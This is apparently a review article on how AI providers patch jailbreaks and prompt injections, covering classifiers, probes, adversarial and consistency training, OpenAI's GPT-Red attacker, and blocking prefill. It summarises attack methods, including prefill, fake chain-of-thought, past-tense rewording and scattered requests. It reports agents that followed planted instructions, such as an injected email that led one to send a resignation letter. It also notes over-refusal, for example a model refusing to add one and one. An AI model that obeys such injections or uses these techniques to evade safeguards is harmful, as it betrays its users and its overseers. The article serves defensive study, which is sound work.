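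The quality of the generating model mattered less than the number of examples it produced. Peng and colleagues compared generators with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Replacing the weakest generator with the strongest cut the attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, though not every step up in quality helped. The other defences barely benefited. A provider with limited computing power would therefore do better to generate more examples than to use a better generator.

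The benchmark measures false positives on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. All five methods refused more of these prompts than the original system did, though Guard Fine-tuning refused only slightly more. The test is easy because the methods had used other WildChat prompts as their examples of ordinary requests, and because the collection had already been filtered for inappropriate content, which probably removed many of the borderline requests that a stricter guard would wrongly block.

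Peng and colleagues also write that a fast patch is enough when an attacker needs weeks of help from a jailbroken model, because a provider that reacts within days can cut the project short. The patch comes too late when a single answer can do serious damage.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Unlike Rapid Response, which needs an attack to learn from, Constitutional Classifiers, introduced by Sharma and colleagues in January 2025, start from a "constitution" that lists categories of forbidden and permitted content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include school chemistry and common medicines. The permitted list is meant to keep the classifier from treating the whole subject as dangerous.

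A language model without safety training writes requests in each category and answers to them. Another model removes answers that are refusals. Software creates more examples from the rest by translating it, paraphrasing it and rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues also give a model descriptions of known techniques and ask it to write new attacks. They add harmless material from contractors, then train one classifier for requests and another for answers.

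A provider can patch the classifiers by editing the constitution to block a new type of harm, or by adding a reported technique to the set of transformations if attackers have found a new way to ask for something already forbidden. In both cases, the pipeline generates new training data for retraining the classifiers.

The 2025 results come from two systems, the first of which was a prototype. In a contest with prizes of up to $15,000, 183 active participants spent an estimated total of 3,000 hours or more trying to get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They submitted 113 reports, none of which had all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for a commercial product.

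The second system had a longer list of permitted content, smaller classifiers and adjusted thresholds. Its refusal rate on ordinary traffic was only 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's, and running the model cost 23.7% more. This version refused over 95% of jailbreaks in the automated test, but the contest participants never attacked it, so their thousands of hours of effort are only indirect evidence that it resists jailbreaks.

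The contest also exposed a software bug that made it seem one participant had found a universal jailbreak. The program around the classifier let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Retraining the classifier would not have fixed this bug, which needed an ordinary software fix.

### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. The task was to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people got past the first question, but nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Four people did so in the last two days. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that Anthropic judged borderline. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

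Their methods included encodings, role play and replacing incriminating words with innocent ones. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and that the average was 50. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to pass. A real attacker has no such help and may not be able to tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week. It said that in normal service it could watch for accounts that repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them and update the system. The challenge therefore tested unpatched classifiers, which withstood hundreds of motivated people for about five days. Mrinank Sharma, who led the team, had told MIT Technology Review that the system was not bulletproof and that the aim was to make jailbreaking hard enough to deter most people.

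### Rapid response in Anthropic's safety rules

Anthropic made fast patching part of its formal safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 is a set of protections in the company's safety policy for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could not rule it out.

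Anthropic's policy requires the company to show that it can find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough to prevent a large increase in risk. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) names jailbreak proliferation as one way to do this and cites Peng and colleagues' work as an important reason to think it is feasible. Anthropic's classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. Their constitution had three categories instead of two, with a middle category for uses that might be legitimate but were related to the threats Anthropic was worried about.

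Anthropic also tested proliferation. It took about 16,000 prompts from the red-teaming of its earlier classifiers and split them in half by date. Training the classifier on attacks proliferated from the earlier half reduced the attack success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%.

This test is closer to a provider's real situation than RapidResponseBench, because people trying to win money wrote the later attacks. But those people were attacking the old classifier and had no chance to adapt to the new one. The prompts were also split by date, so the same person's attempts could fall on both sides, and some later attacks may have been near copies of earlier ones.

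The patch raised false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably lower the rate. A test on everyday chat, such as the one Peng and colleagues used, would barely show this kind of problem, since most users never ask about advanced biology.

Anthropic said it could often adjust a classifier within one to ten days, but that an attack exposing a fundamental weakness might require a new design and take weeks or months. It expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That forecast depends on how often such jailbreaks appear and how quickly Anthropic patches them. If each patch takes ten days, the forecast holds only if a new jailbreak appears at most once every 50 to 100 days, or once every five to ten days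 if each patch takes one day.

Automation has a risk of its own: *Rapid Poison* (2026) found that attackers can feed poisoned data into this pipeline.

### The 2026 successor

By January 2026 Anthropic needed a new classifier design, because Cunningham and colleagues had found two classes of attack that got past the original pair of classifiers. One scatters a harmful request through harmless material and has the model reassemble it. The other has the model disguise its answer. Both make the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues worried that attackers would find versions that reduced its capability even less.

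The new system came from three changes. The first was the "exchange classifier", which judges each answer alongside its request and increased the classifiers' compute use by half. The second was a two-stage cascade that reduced compute use, in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. Because the first classifier never refuses a request itself, the system can tolerate fairly frequent false alarms from it.

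The last change replaced the first stage with a linear probe. As a model processes each token it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that it normally discards. A probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

*p* = σ(*w*·*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are learned parameters, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe adds almost no computation because the main model has already computed *a*. It averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it.

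Each label used to train such a probe covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would push the probe to give those high scores too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange, and the final score is a weighted average of the two scores.

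| System | Computing cost, relative to the original design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The final system had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, at 0.005 per thousand attempts, and red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of testing it.

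The saving in compute is clear, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 serious vulnerabilities. If vulnerabilities occur at random, there would be one or none about 12% of the time, so chance could explain the difference. The prizes and questions also changed during the programme, which makes the rates harder to compare. Cunningham and colleagues also note that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

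Anthropic says the new system's refusal rate is 87% lower than that of the original classifiers, based on a rate of 0.05% compared with the 0.38% measured in 2025. The reduction is about a third when compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the original design. The two intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one.

Engineers can retrain the probe without altering the main model, and about a quarter of the training data was enough. But the probe depends on the activations of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a new model needs a new probe. The second-stage classifier takes only text as input, so it doesn't depend on a specific model.

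Google uses a similar arrangement. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that look for cyberattack requests. This work informed the probes now running in Google's Gemini products. In the team's tests, using a probe and sending the 8% of cases it was least certain about to a full language model gave fewer errors than using either alone. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training on long prompts cost more than ten times as much. A quick patch built from short reported prompts might therefore miss the same attack inside a long document. Kramár and colleagues found a better probe design for long inputs, but say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

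### Looking up refusals instead of retraining

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) want to avoid retraining altogether. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, they argue that repeated fine-tuning is expensive and can make a model forget what it learned earlier. Their system keeps a library of harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal. For every incoming request, it finds the most similar entries and places them before the request as examples of refusals for the main model to imitate. To patch the system, a provider adds examples of the new attack to the library.

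The library started with 50,000 ordinary harmful prompts. The tests used three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The Skeleton Key attack succeeded 53.4% of the time with no defence and 40.6% with a fixed set of refusal examples that did not include it. Four examples of the attack being tested brought the average success rate across the models below 10%. For two of the three attacks tested, the search picked the right examples out of the whole library almost every time once it held 8 to 16 of them.

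The complaint about forgetting applies only partly to Rapid Response, whose best method retrains the guard and leaves the main model unchanged. Guard Few-shot, one of the five methods that Peng and colleagues compared, already looked up similar attacks at run time, but it showed them to the guard rather than the main model. It did worse than fine-tuning. Safety Context Retrieval offers speed and a patch that works on several models at once, but it relies on the main model to follow the examples, so it loses the independent check of a separate classifier. Chen, Wei and colleagues report no loss of ordinary ability, but they measured this on programming, school mathematics and general knowledge, where few questions resemble an attack.

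### Training attacker and guard together

DARWIN, a July 2026 system from Qi and colleagues, trains a guard against an automated attacker, without needing a jailbreak report first. The attacker maintains a pool of jailbreak strategies by collecting them from public sources, combining and altering them, and keeping those that work often enough against a test model. It then attacks the guard, the guard trains on the results, and the cycle repeats. The attacker's success rate against GPT-5.5 is above 90%.

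The guard's training differs from proliferation in an important way. DARWIN disguises harmless requests as well as harmful ones, using the same strategies, and keeps trying until the guard misjudges them or the attempts run out. The guard then has to minimise its errors on both the disguised and the plain versions:

loss = error on disguised prompts + error on plain prompts

If only the harmful requests in the training data are disguised, the guard could learn to flag any role play or odd formatting. This seems to have happened to OpenAI's safeguard. In November 2023, GPT-3.5 refused to add one and one when the request was placed inside a known jailbreak prompt. If the training data also includes harmless requests in the same disguises, the guard has to classify prompts by what the user is asking for.

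Across nine safety benchmarks, the guard caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts, more than any other guard in the comparison. It let through nearly all the requests in six sets of harmless prompts, and did best on two tests of harmless requests that guards tend to block. These are good results on both kinds of error, since a patch that reduces one usually increases the other. But the benchmarks are fixed, and 5% is a high miss rate if an attacker can keep trying.

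DARWIN can train the guard against an attack before anyone uses it on a real product, whereas Rapid Response can start only after at least one attack has succeeded. DARWIN's coverage depends on what its automated attacker can find or invent. If someone discovers a technique and keeps it private, the guard will be trained against it only if DARWIN happens to come up with something similar.

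## Retraining the model or changing its interface

A new classifier leaves the main model unchanged, so an attack that gets past the classifier works as well as it did before. The provider can instead retrain the model to resist the attack, or change the interface so the attack no longer reaches the model.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist attacks by training it on attacks that have already worked. The provider collects these from reports, red-teamers, usage logs or another model that writes attacks. It then pairs each one with the response the model should have given. For a jailbreak, this is a refusal or a safe partial answer, and for a prompt injection, it is a response that ignores the hidden instruction and finishes the user's task. As in ordinary safety training, the model either learns to copy these responses or writes its own for a grader to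 score.

Next, engineers mix the attacks with ordinary data. Some of that data should be harmless but resemble attacks, for the same reason that DARWIN disguises harmless requests. The engineers then train the model on this mix and test it on attacks they held back and on unrelated abilities.

The tests of unrelated abilities matter because training against one fault can seriously damage a model's other abilities. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried to stop Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from agreeing with users' wrong answers. When they trained it on responses from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it agreed with wrong answers slightly more often.

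This risk is the main reason retraining the model takes longer than replacing a classifier. New parameters can change any answer the model gives, so the provider has to repeat its tests of coding, mathematics, other languages and resistance to older jailbreaks. The next version of the model has to pass those tests anyway, so it is often less work to add the attacks to that version's training data and wait. Until that version is released, users have the vulnerable model, protected only by the classifiers.

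Even then, the new training may not stop old techniques. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 with a new safety training method called safe-completion, which aims for a safe answer instead of a flat refusal. According to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*, at least three groups of researchers reported jailbreaks within a day, despite about 5,000 hours of red-teaming before the release. One group obtained instructions for a petrol bomb, which are already widely available, by escalating gradually over four prompts. Peng and colleagues had included this strategy in their benchmark the year before.

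As with classifiers, retraining is difficult partly because there are few examples of attacks. *GPT-Red*, a paper from OpenAI (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026), points out that a model trained on a small collection of known attacks remains vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. OpenAI has responded by training other models to produce attacks.

### The response loop for ChatGPT Atlas

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent, a model that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. Anyone who can get the agent to read their text, for example by emailing the user, can attempt a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes how the company looks for such attacks and responds to them.

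The search uses an attacking model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if it had come across the text. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the injection using this record, and may repeat this several times before submitting a final version. It gets much better feedback than outside attackers, who usually see only the agent's actions because OpenAI does not disclose the agent's full reasoning to users.

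In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI wrote that its attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in human red-teaming or outside reports.

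When OpenAI discovers a new class of attack, it retrains the agent, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. By the time of the post, it had rolled out one retrained version to all Atlas users, so a model-level patch does not always wait for the next major release. OpenAI also uses the records of successful attacks to find weaknesses outside the model, which it can address by changing its monitoring, the safety instructions it places in the model's context, or other safeguards. If OpenAI sees a new technique in real use, it can use it in the same process.

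OpenAI published no before-and-after success rates for the Atlas update, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped. The company compared prompt injection to scams aimed at people and wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a much larger version of the same idea. OpenAI started with a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained it to attack other models, using about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. OpenAI does not release GPT-Red, because it would be equally useful to criminals.

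The training method is self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents improve by competing with each other. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system selects a task, such as searching the web or editing code, and a model to act as defender.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as one search result or the body of an email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as stealing a password.
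3. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the defender, studies the results and submits a final attack.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by altering something a real outsider could not reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
5. The defender carries out the task with the attack in place.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the original task.
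7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The second half of the defender's reward matters because an agent could resist every malicious email by ignoring all email, but it would then be useless.

In smaller experiments with this method, Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate rise as it found a new strategy, drop as the defender learned to resist it, and rise again with the next one. Patching after jailbreak reports follows the same cycle, but here one company ran both the attacker and the defender. Defenders became more robust when they trained against an improving attacker than against a fixed one. An attacker with only one opponent tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks, so OpenAI gave GPT-Red many different opponents.

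OpenAI tested GPT-Red on unfamiliar tasks by recreating the scenarios of a public prompt injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The scenarios and goals differed from those in its training, but GPT-Red had trained against OpenAI's earlier models and may have been familiar with the target. Practice during the test also helped. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it couldn't test drafts on the target, and considerably better when it could. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never try.

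GPT-Red also attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents as well, and cancel another customer's order.

### How much GPT-Red improved GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, whose main version is GPT-5.6 Sol. It had already used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

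The results include what OpenAI calls direct prompt injections, in which a user's message tries to override the instructions of the company that built the product, for instance to make the model reveal a secret PIN. Indirect injections are hidden in material the model reads. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a direct method called the "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attack, which imitates the notes a model writes to itself while reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's text as its own earlier thinking. OpenAI reports that the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and succeeds less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

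The figures for GPT-5.6 come from tests of very different difficulty:

| Test | Attacks that succeeded on GPT-5.6 | How the test differed from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% | New environments, but the same attacker |
| Fake Chain-of-Thought attacks | 4.1% | Attacks from a related attacker that specialised in this method |
| The contest scenarios, with GPT-Red attacking | Below 4% | New scenarios, but the same attacker |
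| Held-out attacks, datasets and types of task | From 11% to almost 50% | Included GPT-Red's strongest attacks and a whole field, coding agents, that OpenAI had left out of this training |
| Human attacks saved from the contest | None, after correcting one grading error | Different attackers, but they had not adapted their attacks to GPT-5.6 |

The 0.05% figure is probably the least useful for judging the risk from outside attackers, because GPT-5.6 had trained against the attacker used in that test, and one with different methods might do better. The range from 11% to almost 50% is a better guide to unfamiliar attacks, though it overstates the everyday risk because OpenAI selected attacks that had worked before. Some grading errors also make a perfect score impossible. The training seems to have carried over to new situations but was noticeably less effective there.

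OpenAI reports no loss of ordinary abilities and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests, but its announcement does not include the scores for either.

These results all concern prompt injection and may not apply to jailbreaks. A model can resist prompt injection by checking where an instruction came from and ignoring it if it came from an outsider, whatever its content. A jailbreak request comes from the user, whom the model is supposed to help, so the model has to judge whether the content is harmful. GPT-Red's training did include some jailbreaks, for which a grader scored how close the defender's answer came to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tried to raise this score and the defender tried to lower it. But Wallace and colleagues write that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and image-based attacks, and that robustness in general "remains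 far from solved".

### Consistency training

Models often refuse a plain request but comply when the same request is disguised. Consistency training teaches a model to respond to the disguised request as it does to the plain one. Nobody has to write example responses, because the model already responds acceptably to the plain request.

Irpan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, took harmful requests from a public collection and disguised them with role play, added text or long lists of harmless requests. They ran the model on both versions and kept the pairs where it refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. This left between 830 and 1,330 pairs, depending on the model. They then trained the model to give its original refusal in response to the disguised request. If *x* is the plain request, *x*′ the disguised one and *y* the model's original response to *x*, training minimises

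loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₍<ₜ₎, *x*′)

where *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* and *y*₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens before it. The loss is small when the model, given the disguised request, finds each token of the refusal likely.

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, this cut the attack success rate from 67.8% to 2.9% on ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, and from 47.2% to 8.4% on a second set containing human-labelled jailbreaks. The tests included some kinds of jailbreak that appeared in training and some that did not, but nobody adapted the attacks to the retrained model. The retrained model also answered fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 89.5% to 77.9% on one test and from 98.1% to 73.1% on another. Those tests were small (86 and 105 prompts), and every prompt was chosen to look harmful, so ordinary users would see far fewer extra refusals. Providers normally add harmless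 examples to the training data. Irpan and colleagues did not, and they expect that doing so would solve the problem.

A variant of the method pushes the model's activations for the disguised request towards those for the plain one. It was gentler but much less effective, leaving Gemini's success rate on ClearHarm at 52.2%.

Consistency training suits a provider that patches often because the current model generates new refusals for each round of training. A stored set reflects the company's policy and the model's abilities when it was made, so it can become outdated. Irpan and colleagues found mixed evidence that newer refusals work better against jailbreaks, since refusals from the previous generation of models sometimes worked just as well. The method also depends on the model refusing a harmful request when it comes without a jailbreak. If the model complies, the training has no good response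 to copy, and careless use could make the model consistently unsafe.

### Learning from its own attempts

In May 2026 a team at New York University changed how the model learns from these pairs. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that a model trained on fixed responses tends to memorise their wording. They use two copies of the model. One, the student, receives the disguised request and writes its own response. The other, the teacher, never changes. It receives the plain request and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's response. For each token, the difference is

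*d*ₜ = log *p*(student writes *y*ₜ, given *x*′) − log *p*(teacher writes *y*ₜ, given *x*)

with both probabilities also depending on the earlier tokens. If the student begins to comply, its words are likely for the student but very unlikely for the teacher, so *d*ₜ is large and training makes those words less likely. If it refuses in its own way, the teacher usually finds the words likely too and little changes. The student therefore gets corrections for mistakes it actually makes, and these change as it improves.

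Han and colleagues trained three small open models on 100 harmful requests disguised as role-play, most of them from the dataset that Peng and colleagues published with *Rapid Response*. They tested the models on held-out requests, using both a fixed set of jailbreaks and attacking models. They trained a separate attacking model against each defended model with reinforcement learning, and gave it up to 40 tries at each request. The table compares the original models with those trained by the older method (fixed responses) and the new one (own responses). The last three columns give scores on tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and instruction following.

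| Model and training | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Science | Maths | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 31.6% | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Fixed responses | 0% | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| Own responses | 0% | 0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 37.8% | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Fixed responses | 4.1% | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
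| Own responses | 0% | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, original | 36.2% | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| Fixed responses | 0% | 0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| Own responses | 1.1% | 0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

The two methods perform almost equally against the fixed attacks, but they differ on both Qwen models against the adaptive attacker. This is a good reason not to judge a patch by replaying old jailbreaks. The older method also scored a perfect 0% on gpt-oss-20b, but a model that can't answer much is hard to jailbreak, and by then this one could barely do arithmetic.

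The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older method, because some of the damage could come from the training settings. Han and colleagues trained it for five to nine passes over the data, at ten times the learning rate they used for their own method, whereas Irpan and colleagues made a single pass. The new method did not always preserve abilities either, and Qwen3-8B lost about 20 percentage points in both science and mathematics with it. Training on the model's own responses also takes longer, about 16 hours in total for the three models compared with roughly 20 minutes for the older method.

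The adaptive attacks were stronger than a fixed list but still narrow. The attacker was a 7-billion-parameter model, and its examples were all role play and invented scenarios, like those in the defenders' training. The near-zero success rates therefore do not show that the models would resist encoded requests or gradual escalation. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the approach to other threats and reports that training against one sometimes protects against another. One of those threats is the prefill attack, which some providers have stopped without any training.

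### Closing a route in the interface

Developers usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends the model a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled as coming from the user or from the assistant, meaning the model. Some APIs let the list end with an unfinished assistant message, which the model then continues. This feature, called prefill, has ordinary uses, such as making the model answer in a particular data format. As recently as January 2025, Anthropic expanded it to work with tools.

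An attacker can use prefill to write the beginning of an answer that agrees to a harmful request. This is a stronger form of the attack in which Wei and colleagues told a model to begin its reply with enthusiastic agreement, because the model only has to continue the answer. Safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, where a refusal would normally appear, and the attacker has already written those tokens.

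Retraining can make a model more likely to switch to refusing after such an opening. The simpler fix is for the API to reject any request that ends with an assistant message. The model then never receives the opening, however the attacker words it. Like a proper software patch, this sets *p*(*x*), in the notation used earlier, to zero for every prompt of that form, which training cannot guarantee.

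In *Sockpuppeting*, Kien Do (2026) tested the attack 420 times on each model for the security company Trend Micro. It succeeded on all seven models that accepted prefill, at rates from 0.5% on GPT-4o mini to 15.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It never succeeded on three models whose APIs rejected prefill. The successes were not necessarily serious, and included revealing a system prompt and writing a harmless demonstration of a common website flaw. Trend Micro also sells the scanner that Do used. But the difference between the two groups does not depend on how strictly anyone grades the answers.

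The same test shows that blocking prefill in one service may not block it in others that offer the same model. OpenAI's API rejects prefill, and Do quotes an OpenAI engineer explaining that it "gets around some of our policy/safety training". Yet Do could use prefill on GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service, where 1.4% of attempts succeeded. Google's cloud service accepted prefill for Gemini but rejected it for Claude Opus 4.6. Popular programs for running open models locally accept it by default, so each operator has to block it.

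Anthropic has removed prefill one model at a time. Its *Claude Platform release notes* record that Claude Opus 4.6 dropped the feature on 5 February 2026. In October, developers moving from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5 were warned that prefill could cause an error there too. The notes give no reason for either change. In *Bug*, a report on Google's developer forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity describes long jobs that failed with this error after several minutes. The tool itself had probably left an unfinished assistant message at the end of the conversation.

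Rejecting a final assistant message also leaves related attacks open. A user can still ask the model to begin its reply by agreeing, or send a conversation with an invented earlier assistant message. The most effective attacks in Do's test combined prefill with an invented earlier promise to comply. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a newer check that makes some editing of earlier messages harder. If a developer sends back a record of the model's reasoning after changing anything that came before it, the API can reject the request or discard the record. Anthropic does not present the check as a safety measure, and it applies only to conversations that include such a record.

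A similar fix can limit the damage from prompt injection. Hidden instructions may tell an agent to put private data into a web address and open it, which sends the data to whoever owns the site. Since 7 October 2026, the web-fetching tool in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, has opened only addresses that have already appeared in certain places, such as the user's messages, search results or pages it fetched earlier. The agent may still follow the hidden instructions, but the tool will not open an address that appears only in the model's own output. The rule covers only that tool, so an agent that can also send email or run commands may have other ways to leak the data.

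## Whether patches hold against new variants

A patch almost always stops the attack that prompted it, because the provider checks for that before release. But attackers change their prompts, so it is more useful to know how different an attack has to be before it gets through again. Researchers have tested this with variants that differ from the reported attack to varying degrees.

| New attack | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
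|---|---|---|
| The same prompt | The patch works and has reached the product | Whether it reacts to anything except that wording |
| A paraphrase | The patch does not depend on exact words | Whether it covers other harmful requests |
| The same technique with a new request | The patch recognises the technique | Whether attackers can switch to another one |
| A technique absent from the training data | The patch gives some protection against attacks that nobody has reported | Whether it survives an attacker who studies it |
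| An adaptive attack | The patch resisted the best attack these testers could find with their budget | What a better or richer attacker would find |

The order is only approximate. A small change of wording sometimes does more damage than a new technique, and an adaptive attacker may use either.

### Repeating the same prompt

Known prompts are the easiest to detect. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that searches for stored attacks similar in meaning to the incoming prompt. It detected every prompt built on two well-known fixed templates, and 87.5% of a varied collection of jailbreaks from public use.

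A patch that reliably recognises a prompt may still fail if the attacker keeps trying. If it blocks 99% of attempts, close to the rate Anthropic reported for its Fable 5 patch, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has the 63% chance of at least one success calculated earlier (1 − 0.99^100).

Real tries are not independent, partly because a 99% block rate can arise in different ways. Each prompt might get through 1% of the time because the model's answers vary. Or the classifier might always pass 1% of prompts and block the rest, since a classifier normally gives the same text the same score. In the second case, resending a blocked prompt would achieve nothing, and the attacker would need 100 different prompts for the same 63% chance.

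Models also resist some requests much better than others. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) attacked OpenAI's GPT-4o by putting harmful requests into the past tense. The first try worked on 57% of the requests. If every try had independently had that chance of success, practically every request would have succeeded within 20 tries, but only 88% did. This calculation overestimates the attacker's success on a mixed set of requests like this one, because extra tries add nothing for requests that have already worked and little for those that the model nearly always refuses. It can also underestimate the success of an attacker who learns from each failure and so has a better chance on the next try.

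Account bans cut the series short. Let *p* be the chance that a try succeeds and *q* the chance that a failed try gets the account closed. Each try then ends the series with a success (probability *p*) or a ban (probability (1 − *p*)*q*), so the chance of succeeding before the ban is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

If *p* is 1% and *q* is 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the attacker's chance of success is about 9% instead of 63%. With ten such accounts, the chance rises to about 62%, so bans help most where new accounts are hard to get. The provider can't make *q* very high, because classifiers also flag harmless users. In a prompt injection, the person who planted the instructions may have no account to close.

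### Changing the tense

OpenAI's November 2023 patch for GPT-3.5 lost much of its effect when Shen and colleagues paraphrased the jailbreak prompts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested a simpler attack that used no jailbreak template. They took 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one up to 20 times as a question about the past. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4 judged at least one answer harmful. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with the future tense.

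| Model | Plain request | Past tense, 20 tries | Future tense, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

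Providers have since replaced these models, but the results are still a good example of a gap that nobody had thought to train for. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that safety training carries over fairly well to other languages, yet here it did not carry over to the past tense. They suggest that the models treated questions about history as less harmful than questions about the future, or that the training data contained more harmful requests in the future tense than in the past tense.

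Two of the results bear directly on patching. R2D2's developers had trained it against an older automated attack that adds machine-optimised text to a prompt, but the past-tense attack still succeeded more often on R2D2 than on any other model in the table. R2D2 was also by far the weakest against plain requests. The second result compares two OpenAI models, using a different judge. Prompts from the older attack, optimised on another model, worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% to the newer GPT-4o. The past-tense attack worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% to GPT-4o.

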